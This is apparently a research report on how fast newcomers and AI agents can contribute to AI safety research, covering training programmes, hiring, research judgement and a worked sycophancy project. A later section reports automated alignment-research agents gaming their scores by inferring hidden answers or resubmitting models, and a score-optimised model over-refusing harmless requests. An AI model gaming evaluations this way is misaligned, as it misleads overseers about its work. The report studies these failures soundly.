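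The figures would be a poor forecast for a surge even if the programmes caused all of these outcomes. A surge would probably accept a much larger share of volunteers, and it would have far fewer mentors per person. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. If five experienced people mentored a hundred volunteers, giving each volunteer an hour a week would take 20 hours of each mentor's week.

### What machine-learning specialists still have to learn

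A machine-learning engineer can skip much of the technical training but may know little about the problems that safety researchers are trying to solve. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. The table gives the share who had never heard of each concept or knew only its name.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
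|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |

Not knowing a term is weak evidence of not understanding a field. In the same survey, 41% of respondents were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a specialised topic within machine learning. But the results may also understate the gap, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied. People interested in safety were probably more likely to reply, and roughly one respondent in eleven already worked on it.

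Anyone can learn these definitions in an hour, but unlearning assumptions that would lead to bad experiments takes longer. Among experts who knew little about scalable oversight, 41% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. An engineer who believes this may see little point in testing whether a model resists being shut down. The experts' opinions hardly changed after Field had them read a short passage about AI, so a surge team shouldn't expect much from an introductory talk.

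*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that mid-career professionals need perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop. That is plausible for communications, operations and management jobs, which the paper mainly discusses. One reader doubted that this was enough in general, but accepted that someone in operations might learn the basics and pick up the rest at work. A researcher who starts with only the basics may spend a month on an idea that others have already tried.

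The technical skills take longer. ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn its material on their own: 2.6 for the basics of neural networks, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) and 1.3 for evaluations. The course spent a week on each. Participants' average self-rated confidence rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 in interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations, though some got only about halfway through the interpretability material.

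Evaluations were therefore the quickest subject to learn, which fits with newcomers being able to run established tests in their first week. Several participants still wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation good. Only one of the 26 participants named evaluations as their favourite part of the course, while nine chose interpretability, so a surge organiser may have to persuade volunteers to work on evaluations.

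### Months spent getting hired

Many accounts of how hard it is to enter the field are about recruitment. In 2026, interviewers spoke to seven people who lead organisations or match candidates with jobs, and to 18 professionals who were trying to move into AI safety after an average of 15 years' work in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. One of these professionals spent eight months in an eight-stage hiring process for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders, and a work trial.

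Seven of the professionals no longer felt they could keep trying. One employer had received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the professionals came to the interviewers through an earlier article on the same subject, so people with frustrating experiences are probably overrepresented. Many also wanted jobs outside research. An eight-month selection process also doesn't measure how long the successful candidate would take to learn the job.

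Career switchers can do useful work well before they find a paid job. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of volunteering and courses alongside freelance web design. In that time Marais rebuilt one organisation's website and redesigned another's events page, but had no confirmed paid work in the field. The time until Marais's first contract would therefore greatly overestimate the time to a first useful task.

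Fellowships also tend to start long after applications close. ARENA's participants started their five-week course 11 weeks after the application deadline. LASR Labs's 13-week January 2027 programme starts 16 weeks after its deadline, and MATS's autumn 2026 fellows also waited 16 weeks, for a ten-week programme. SPAR's spring 2026 projects began sooner, less than five weeks after applications closed, probably in part because people could do them remotely and keep their jobs.

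People whose first application fails wait much longer to contribute. About 26% of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 programme had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Some of them will have learned a good deal between applications, so their delay is due partly to learning and partly to hiring, and nobody has measured the two separately.

Fellowships partly serve to help people get hired. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Résumés and references mainly help people get a job. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to their career. Publications would matter much less in a surge once its organisers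 had decided to take someone on.

In an emergency, an organisation could select people in a few days, though it would make more mistakes. The time people need to leave their jobs, arrange childcare or get a visa would be harder to shorten. ARENA gave successful applicants about six weeks' notice, and eight of the 35 people it selected still couldn't come.

### Likely ranges for different newcomers

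The ranges below count from a newcomer's first day of full-time work with regular expert help, so they exclude the time hiring takes. "Measured" means a programme or exercise has recorded people reaching the milestone in about that time. The other ranges are inferred from the lengths of programmes, the learning times participants reported, and the skills each group lacks.

| Newcomer | First useful task | First completed project | Independent research |
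|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer or researcher | 1 to 10 days (inferred) | 10 to 17 weeks (measured, for selected fellows) | 3 to 15 months (inferred) |
| Software engineer, or scientist who can program | 1 to 5 weeks (inferred) | 15 to 22 weeks (inferred) | 6 months to 2 years (inferred) |
| Biologist, doctor or other specialist who can't program | 1 day to 1 week, judging a model's answers (measured in one workshop) | 3 to 6 months, as part of a team (inferred) | 2 years or more (inferred) |
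| Policy professional or generalist | 1 to 2 weeks, supporting a research team (inferred) | 6 months to a year (inferred) | 2 years or more (inferred) |

The only measured range for projects runs from the length of the shortest MATS programme to the four months of Anthropic's fellowship, and not everyone finishes in that time. The table adds five weeks for software engineers and scientists to take a course like ARENA's. The strongest of them may not need the course, since Anthropic doesn't require machine-learning experience and has had successful fellows from physics and mathematics. The workshop range applies to testing a model's answers, not to designing experiments, because it comes from a workshop where faith leaders found faults in ChatGPT within a day.

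The figures for independent research are the least certain. MATS expects its best fellows to work with a lot of autonomy after about three months, and its extensions end roughly 9 to 15 months after a fellow starts. Neither figure measures when people can do research on their own. LASR Labs warns that learning to recognise promising projects often takes many years.

A ten-week project would be too long for a 60-day wait, and would fit into a 90-day wait only if the newcomer started within the first three weeks, with a mentor and a research question already in place.

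## Research judgement and execution skill

Newcomers can do useful tasks much sooner than independent research because the two depend on different skills. Execution skill is the ability to carry out a chosen experiment quickly and correctly. Research taste is needed to choose the experiment and interpret surprising results.

A project on sparse autoencoders illustrates the difference between research judgement and execution skill well, partly because the researchers wrote openly about their early mistakes. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into simpler features, and they had been the most fashionable subject in interpretability for about a year and a half. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they helped with a practical task.

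### Choosing the question

Most researchers had judged a sparse autoencoder by how accurately they could rebuild the model's original activity from its features. That is easy to measure, but a sparse autoencoder could score well without helping anyone understand or control a model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed testing sparse autoencoders on probing instead. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something about the text the model is processing, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

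This was a good question because either answer would be useful. Researchers already used probes and had a plausible reason to expect sparse autoencoders to improve them, especially when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. If sparse autoencoders didn't help even then, that would count against them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reported a similar test in 2025. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that they could measure objectively and on which sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. They reasoned that if the method would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, it should already make something new possible.

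### Noticing a misleading result

After a two-week sprint, Kantamneni and Engels reported that sparse autoencoders were a useful addition to a researcher's tools. Probes built on them beat ordinary probes in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with very few examples. A few months later, the full paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A surge team with 60 days might have had time only for the first report.

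The full paper used a stricter comparison, because trying many versions of a new method and reporting the one that did best on the final test will probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers chose among five ordinary methods using only practice data, then measured how well the chosen method did on new data. They repeated the test with the new probes added to the options. Across 113 datasets with plenty of examples, they chose the new probes 14 times, and average performance fell slightly. The new probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce either.

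At first, the probes used only the model's activity at the end of each text. When the researchers let the new probes use the whole text, the share of datasets on which they beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But this gave the new probes more information than the ordinary ones. When the researchers built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

A colleague who checked the code for the 19.6% result might have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the choice of comparison. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) describe promising results repeatedly disappearing once they had tried hard to find a strong alternative. They found this discouraging because they wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the alternatives.

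In *My Research Process*, Nanda warns that researchers who aren't sceptical enough don't notice the problem, because to them it just feels like doing research, so a newcomer can't count on feeling doubtful at the right moment. As a precaution, a colleague who expects the opposite result could design the comparison.

### Deciding when to stop

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones that used unfamiliar tricks to get past a model's safeguards. Ordinary probes were almost perfect at this, and probes based on sparse autoencoders did worse. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

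The team found this disheartening but wouldn't have changed direction because of it alone. It made sparse autoencoders a lower priority because several other groups, including Kantamneni and colleagues, had also got negative results, and convincing successes were rare. It kept them for narrower uses, such as finding faults in datasets.

Experts still disagree about whether this was the right decision. One reader of *Takeaways* argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might lose such a test, and that the method's main purpose is to find things researchers don't yet know to look for. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that tests with clean labels and familiar data may underestimate the method. However, Kantamneni and colleagues did test wrong labels and unfamiliar text, and Goodfire, as an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in the answer.

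Whole research programmes take even longer to judge. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic over the previous year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include an urgent need to investigate models' real misbehaviour, so the change doesn't prove that the earlier programme was a mistake.

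### Why execution skill develops faster

Much of the work on the probing project was routine. The researchers trained 5,650 small classifiers, using five ordinary methods with ten settings each on 113 datasets, and repeated this with different amounts of data. Kantamneni cleaned most of the datasets and ran the ordinary methods, while Engels ran the sparse autoencoders and came up with the stricter comparison. A newcomer who could program could have done a lot of the cleaning and running from written instructions.

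Programmers find out about most of their mistakes quickly. A crash shows up within seconds, and a probe doing no better than chance on an easy dataset shows up within minutes. Some mistakes stay hidden for longer. For example, giving a model text in the wrong chat format may make its answers only slightly worse, so nobody notices that the results are unreliable.

Feedback on research ideas is much slower than feedback on code. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year. If each idea took three months, testing 20 would take five years, whereas a programmer can run 20 tests in a morning. *A Model of Research Skill*, which draws on interviews with successful researchers, also suggests that feedback is worse in research than in programming.

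Nanda therefore advises beginners to start with the skills that give the fastest feedback. He suggests they spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with questions borrowed from a mentor or a published paper. Someone who followed this plan in full would spend six to eight weeks, or nearly all of a 60-day wait, before starting a larger project.

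A mentor can help newcomers develop research judgement faster. Olah suggests that researchers write down a list of ideas, have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings they disagree about. At three minutes an idea, a newcomer could get 20 ratings in an hour. Nanda recommends predicting the mentor's answer first and, if the prediction is wrong, finding out why.

A newcomer also risks learning the mentor's mistakes. Olah quotes the researcher Christian Szegedy, who said most of his errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and most of his best work was on ideas everyone had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to tell the story.

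Taste can also make up for a missing technical skill. Other researchers had trained a model to play Othello, a board game with black and white discs. They found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, but only with a complicated probe. Nanda noticed that the activity of one part of the model alternated from move to move. He guessed that the model represented discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains that a simple probe works if it looks for "my colour" and "opponent's colour". Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours, although he had never trained a probe before. He credits his experience of interpretability, but also thinks he was lucky.

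### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Organisations usually divide these skills among several people. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), MATS staff interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and other experts in early 2024 about who the field needed. The paper sorts researchers into three types, but notes that experienced people often fit more than one.

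| Type | Main strength | How they develop | Hiring from outside the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Creates research directions by linking theory and experiments | Wide reading and long debates with experts | Nearly impossible |
| Iterator | Carries out experiments quickly and learns from each one | Many experiments, plus discussion with other researchers | Possible, but may take six months or more of training |
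| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates well | Ordinary work experience, plus some knowledge of the field | Often works, even with little AI safety experience |

The six months are for preparing someone for a job, so an Iterator from another field could still do a useful task in the first week of a surge.

The safety teams at large AI companies most wanted Iterators, because they had long lists of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 most wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted more Connectors, since a small organisation usually forms around one founder's ideas. One interviewee complained that many "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas.

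In a reply to a reader, yams wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. A real group of volunteers wouldn't match these proportions exactly, but they suggest that a surge needs many people to run experiments, roughly one manager for every five of them, and very few people to set the direction.

Readers raised two good objections. One pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, so the answers would understate the value of people who might found new organisations. Another wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team considered managers its most important hire at the time. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need managers most urgently and still need fewer managers than Iterators.

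### What hiring managers expect from AI

MATS Research repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical teams still strongly preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

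These are managers' opinions, and MATS Research describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. It hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need, which is a reason to be cautious about the newer forecasts. Wilmers and colleagues found a shift towards judgement in Anthropic's hiring, which fits the forecasts, but Anthropic is only one company and has unusually good access to AI.

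If the managers are right, newcomers are losing their easiest way into research, because AI agents can increasingly do the execution work that people learn fairly quickly. A surge would then need fewer people to write experiments and more who could notice that a 19.6% success rate came from an unfair comparison, a skill that is much harder to teach in two months.

### Whether newcomers can do original research

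Many people think newcomers can't do original research. yams and colleagues write that most people need years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully, and that MATS gets more reliable results by choosing applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there".

The probing project is evidence against a strong version of this view. Kantamneni and Engels led it as part of MATS, and the paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. Google DeepMind's team cited it as one reason for changing direction. But the two weren't complete newcomers. Both were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Engels had led two interpretability papers in 2024. They also had help from Nanda, who proposed the question and advised throughout, and guidance from two other experienced researchers.

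In another example, a project in Anthropic's fellowship, led by Ayonrinde, improved the J-lens, a method the company's researchers had developed for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The J-lens averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of which are very noisy. The new version sorted the model's activity into groups and learned to discard those that gave poor readings, which made it better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. This was original work, but it built on an existing method, and a member of the team that had invented the method took part. Fellows also vary in experience, so a fellow isn't necessarily new to research.

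People early in their careers can therefore produce original results that matter to experts, at least when a mentor helps and the general direction is already clear. Neither case shows that someone with no research experience can choose a good direction alone.

Outsiders might still see something that insiders miss. Olah warns that researchers' taste depends heavily on the people around them, so a whole community can share a mistake. For example, Smith and colleagues suspected that the interpretability community had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders. But this case is weak evidence that outsiders notice such mistakes better, because much of the correction came from people who had worked on the method themselves.

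Knowledge of another subject may be a more dependable advantage. One of the 113 datasets contained sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers suspected that many of the labels were wrong, so they had three AI models judge 1,000 sentences. The majority of the models disagreed with 25% of the labels, whereas the dataset's creators had found 13% disagreement with human judges. One sentence marked as ungrammatical was "They persuaded it to rain." A linguist would recognise this as a standard example, in which the "it" of "it is raining" doesn't refer to anything that can be persuaded. An engineer might think the label was an error because the words are in a normal order. An hour with a linguist would have helped the team decide how far to trust the AI judges.

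### How to measure research taste

Organisations can measure parts of execution skill with a timed programming test. To assess research taste, the people MATS interviewed in 2024 mostly relied on conversations between the candidate and several experts, usually over weeks. In 2025, some said that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision.

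A better measure would compare people's judgements with how projects turned out. An organiser could collect pairs of finished but unpublished projects, show people only the original proposals, and ask which project produced the more useful result. Guessing would score 50% on average. Someone who got 60% right on 40 pairs would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the test couldn't distinguish their judgement from guessing. With 400 pairs the margin would be about 5 points, but at five minutes a pair the test would take 33 hours, and few organisations have that many suitable projects.

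Experts would also have to agree on which results were useful, perhaps a year or more after each project ended. They couldn't just count successes, because the probing project influenced another team's plans even though it failed to show that sparse autoencoders helped.

Neither MATS study tested anyone's judgement in this way. The organisations interviewed in 2025 suggested the simpler step of having mentors rate each fellow's taste, execution speed, communication and independence on a standard form. This would make references easier to compare, but they would still be mentors' opinions. A surge team could add some direct evidence with little effort by having volunteers write down what they expect before each experiment. Over two months, these records would show how well each person predicts the results of individual experiments, though not whether they can choose a good research direction.

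## Dividing a research project between experts and newcomers

Few newcomers can choose a good research question within two months, but many can help answer one if an experienced researcher divides the work well. The researcher chooses the question, decides what would count as an answer, separates the parts that other people can check, writes a brief for each, schedules reviews, and combines the results.

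Suppose an expert and six newcomers, three of whom can program, have six weeks to reduce a model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a real project on the same problem in which AI agents did most of the work. Much of the procedure would also suit a human team.

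### Fixing the question

The goal "make the model less sycophantic" is too vague to divide into tasks. A model might drop a correct answer when the user objects, praise a bad essay, or side with the user in a family quarrel, and a fix for one of these may not help with the others. Chen and colleagues defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. Their three tests covered factual questions, requests for feedback and accounts of personal conflicts. They held back a fourth test, in which the user keeps pressing a false assumption over several messages, to check whether a fix worked on unfamiliar conversations.

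For each test, they measured how much of the possible improvement a new version of the model had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. They then multiplied the three shares together and took the cube root. Shares of 60%, 40% and 10% give 29%, while an ordinary average would give 37%. If the model fails to improve on even one test, the result is zero, so nobody can succeed by fixing only the easiest kind of sycophancy.

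Before training starts, the expert should write down which result would count as success. That might be a combined score of at least 20% (the study's main run on sycophancy reached 26%), an improvement on the held-back test, and no clear loss of ability in maths or following instructions. A model that always contradicts the user could pass a poorly designed sycophancy test, so the target should also cover conversations in which the user is right.

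### Separating the parts and writing the briefs

The expert can now split the project into parts and ask of each whether written instructions and a cheap check would be enough.

| Part | Who does it | How someone checks it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define sycophancy and set the target | Expert | Another researcher imagines a bad model that would pass | Expert-directed |
| Choose the tests and hold one back | Expert, from the newcomers' shortlist | No cheap check | Expert-directed |
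| Inspect each test's questions and answers | Two newcomers | Compare their separate verdicts | Delegable |
| Measure the untrained model | One programmer | A colleague repeats the run | Delegable |
| Choose which training methods to try | Expert | Results arrive days later | Expert-directed |
| Write the training examples | Three non-programmers | Expert reads a random sample | Delegable |
| Train and score each version | Three programmers | A colleague repeats the best runs | Delegable |
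| Sort the conversations in which the model still gives in | All six newcomers | Two people sort each one | Delegable |
| Join the results and judge whether the fix would work elsewhere | Expert | No cheap check | Expert-directed |

Inspecting a test is a good first job for a newcomer. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate test. They checked that the official answers were right, that the test differed from the others, that it would run quickly enough, and that the model was being sycophantic rather than misunderstanding the question. At two minutes an item, a newcomer could inspect four tests in a day.

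The agents' briefing would also work for people. It had five parts: a definition of the behaviour to fix, an explanation of the scoring, a list of the tests with the model's current score on each and a hint about what would raise it, a warning that a hidden test would follow, and the rules, such as not using test questions for training.

The brief for people writing training examples could ask for 400 pairs of messages. In each pair, the user states a correct belief about a fact in one message and a wrong one about the same fact in the other. The messages are otherwise identical, so the model has to learn to respond to whether the belief is true. The brief should include three finished pairs, one rejected pair with the reason, and the name of someone who can answer questions.

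Programmers should describe each method before they train with it. The agents in the study had to write a short paper on what they would do and why they expected it to work. The software froze the paper before they saw any results, so they couldn't change the explanation to fit the score. A newcomer could write a half-page version in twenty minutes.

### Review points

Reviews are most useful just before a mistake would become hard to fix. In the sycophancy project, the expert could review the untrained model's scores before training starts, the first 20 pairs before anyone writes the other 380, and the first trained version before the programmers make ten more. The team should open the held-back test only at the end, so that it doesn't become another practice test.

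Weekly reviews can work with far larger groups. *Crowd Research* (Vaish, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes three university projects that more than 1,500 people joined over two years, 74% of them from institutions with little access to research. The professors chose the initial ideas. Each week they set a goal that took five to ten hours, and participants then spent a day commenting and voting on one another's work. The professors and their assistants read the most popular submissions before an hour-long video meeting about what to do next.

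The projects led to papers at leading computer science conferences, so inexperienced people can contribute to open-ended research under this system. But a 60-day wait allows only eight weekly cycles, and the 1,500 participants include people who took part only briefly. Voters may also miss an error that most newcomers share. An expert who borrows the method should read a few submissions at random as well as those with the most votes.

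### How a division fails

The parts of a project can each be done correctly and still not fit together. One programmer might measure the untrained model with an instruction to be honest at the start of each conversation, while another measures the trained version without it. Both scores would be accurate, but the difference between them wouldn't show the effect of the training alone. Or the writers might produce only short factual questions, so the training does nothing for requests for feedback. To find such problems early, the team could take ten examples from writing to final score in the first two days.

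The expert can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct results if the results share a flaw, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. Suppose three tests each miss a sycophantic model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if all three use questions about simple facts and the model flatters people only about their opinions, the figure could be close to 20%. The expert can't tell which case applies unless the newcomers report where their questions came from.

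A measure can miss the goal even when everyone follows instructions. Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single test of prompt injection. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a related one, and on another it did worse than no training. In a separate run on sycophancy, the agents could use only unusual methods. The winning method scored higher on the three tests than the winner found without that restriction, but it did worse in new conversations written by another AI model. When agents tried to fix ten problems at once in a larger model, the version with the highest score, 48, had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best version that passed all the checks scored only 22. A newcomer whose only feedback is the score could easily make the same choices in good faith.

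Clues also get lost when work passes between people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists an experiment called relay programming, in which people worked on mathematical programming puzzles in short turns. The groups found this hard, perhaps partly because of the puzzles themselves. One participant made the most progress when the notes ended with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other puzzles came with up to ten pages of notes and no next step, and reading the notes could take up a whole ten-minute turn.

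In the sycophancy project, the people who write the training examples should therefore also read the conversations in which the trained model fails. They are the most likely to notice, for example, that the model gives in only when the user mentions being a doctor, and that none of their examples included a doctor. Each handover note should be short, give the next step and mention anything odd, even if the writer can't explain it.

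### Eight consultancies and a three-day task

In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) report the best direct test of whether outsiders can carry out well-specified safety research. They approached 97 companies about a two-month alignment project, including 40 from a list of machine-learning consultancies they had compiled. Twenty companies applied, and eight took part in a trial in July and August 2025.

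Each company had the equivalent of two full-time people for three days. The companies had to build a method for removing knowledge from a model in several stages, add it to existing research code, and report their progress every day. They could ask questions in a chat channel. Two machine-learning researchers scored the work, mainly on whether it was technically correct and the experiments were rigorous and repeatable.

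Three companies scored above 90% and earned a recommendation for technical safety work. Two scored between 50% and 70% and earned a conditional one, and three scored below 50%. Because the sample was only eight companies, the share of similar companies that would earn at least a conditional recommendation could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine-tenths. These eight had applied and passed a selection process, so a randomly chosen consultancy would probably do worse. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, though two companies worked for free.

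The researchers also estimated how many consultancy employees could train a model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why training had gone wrong. They found 403 firms that offered machine-learning services, with about 3.3 million staff, and used keyword searches and AI models to assess online CVs. Their central estimate was 1,121 people, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% range from 252 to 3,165. The central estimate is nearly twice the number of technical safety researchers counted in 2025.

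That estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the researchers' starting assumptions about how rare suitable people are. In a trial on 585 CVs, the method correctly rejected about 93% of the unsuitable ones, but at that rate it would still wrongly accept more than 200,000 of 3.3 million people. It also found only nine suitable people among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, for whom it had less information, and the researchers recognise that this is far too low.

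Even highly competent companies wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the results and take responsibility for the project's direction. A surge team could therefore hire a strong consultancy for the parts of the sycophancy project that can be delegated, but it would still need its own expert for the rest.

Schons and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All 16 runs scored between 30% and 40%. Most agents wrote reasonable code, but few finished removing any knowledge and none completed the final evaluation. These were 2025 models, and within a year newer ones were running whole research projects.

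### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments by itself. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine such agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on using a weak model to train a stronger one. This problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

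The score was the share of the gap that the training recovered. For example, suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model gets 70% after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The difference is very large even allowing for the agents' advantages. The agents could invent new methods, and they worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week.

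Not all the methods worked outside the setting where they were developed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, but the second-best made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so a better attempt might have succeeded.

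Some agents also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had tried to make their tests hard to cheat but had not predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught.

The August study by Chen and colleagues covered ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods and tried them on small models for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to develop each idea.

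The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people submitted their ideas once, without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. On three of the problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, and a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the fault in an afternoon. The study is therefore strong evidence that agents can search through many methods, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

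The study also found that 30 new runs given a human idea to start from did about as well as 30 others left to choose their own direction, a result that is harder to explain away than the previous one.

The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from the 39 attempts, though they caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

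They also trained an early, unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on data that a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had designed. After about 60 hours, it scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than April's trial on a production model, but Sonnet 5 had been working to improve that same audit score, and the audit covered only the ten problems.

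### Where this leaves people

A task with a clear brief and a quick score is easy to give to a newcomer or an AI agent. In the sycophancy project, agents could now write the training examples and train each version. They could also choose the methods, which the table left to the expert. Agents cost Chen and colleagues about $4 an hour to run, excluding computing for the experiments, while the human researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues still inspected the tests by hand, and they suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

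People still make a clear difference in building tests. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent at Meta created tests for other research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the test that the agent designed alone, so that test was too easy to be useful. On a test of whether authors' replies answer their reviewers' criticisms, Claude scored 83% when a person had given the agent a one-sentence aim and 66% when a person had written detailed instructions and selected the sources. On a test of avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the corresponding scores were 91% and 84%. Each test had only ten tasks, so the smaller gap may be due to chance.

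In April, by contrast, Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different but vague starting point improved the results, while prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made them worse. This is probably because those agents could see from a score when they were wrong. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a test measures the right thing, so on that task the agent depends more on what the person tells it.

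People also have to help when agents get stuck. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports a survey of AI-assisted work in which people stepped in to deal with the most serious difficulty in 447 of 588 tasks, for example by supplying missing context or changing the method. Checking an agent's finished method can be fairly quick. Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking methods than they would have spent inventing them, but they expect checking to become harder as agents' ideas become less familiar.

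With good agents, the expert in the sycophancy project would use the six newcomers differently. Two could write new test conversations based on situations they know from work, such as a patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis. Two could look for cheating by repeating the best runs and reading the code and conversations behind them. The other two could try the winning method on a different model and on questions the agents had never seen. The expert would still decide whether the results were enough to trust the fix.

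## Whether AI assistants shorten the learning period

Newcomers in a surge would have AI assistants from the first day, so the ramp-up times estimated earlier may be too long. An assistant could help someone finish a task sooner, learn the work sooner, or take up less of a colleague's time, but it may do one of these without the others. For example, a newcomer might use an assistant to repair a scoring program in an hour instead of a day but be no better at repairing the next one alone, and an experienced evaluator might need two hours to check the repair. A study that measured only the newcomer's time would still show a large improvement.

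### Customer service staff

The best evidence that AI helps new staff comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The company gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-3, mainly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. The assistant suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore. Because people got it at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with colleagues who didn't.

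The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced staff. It made little difference to how fast the best staff worked, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New staff without the assistant started at about 1.8 problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached that rate in two months.

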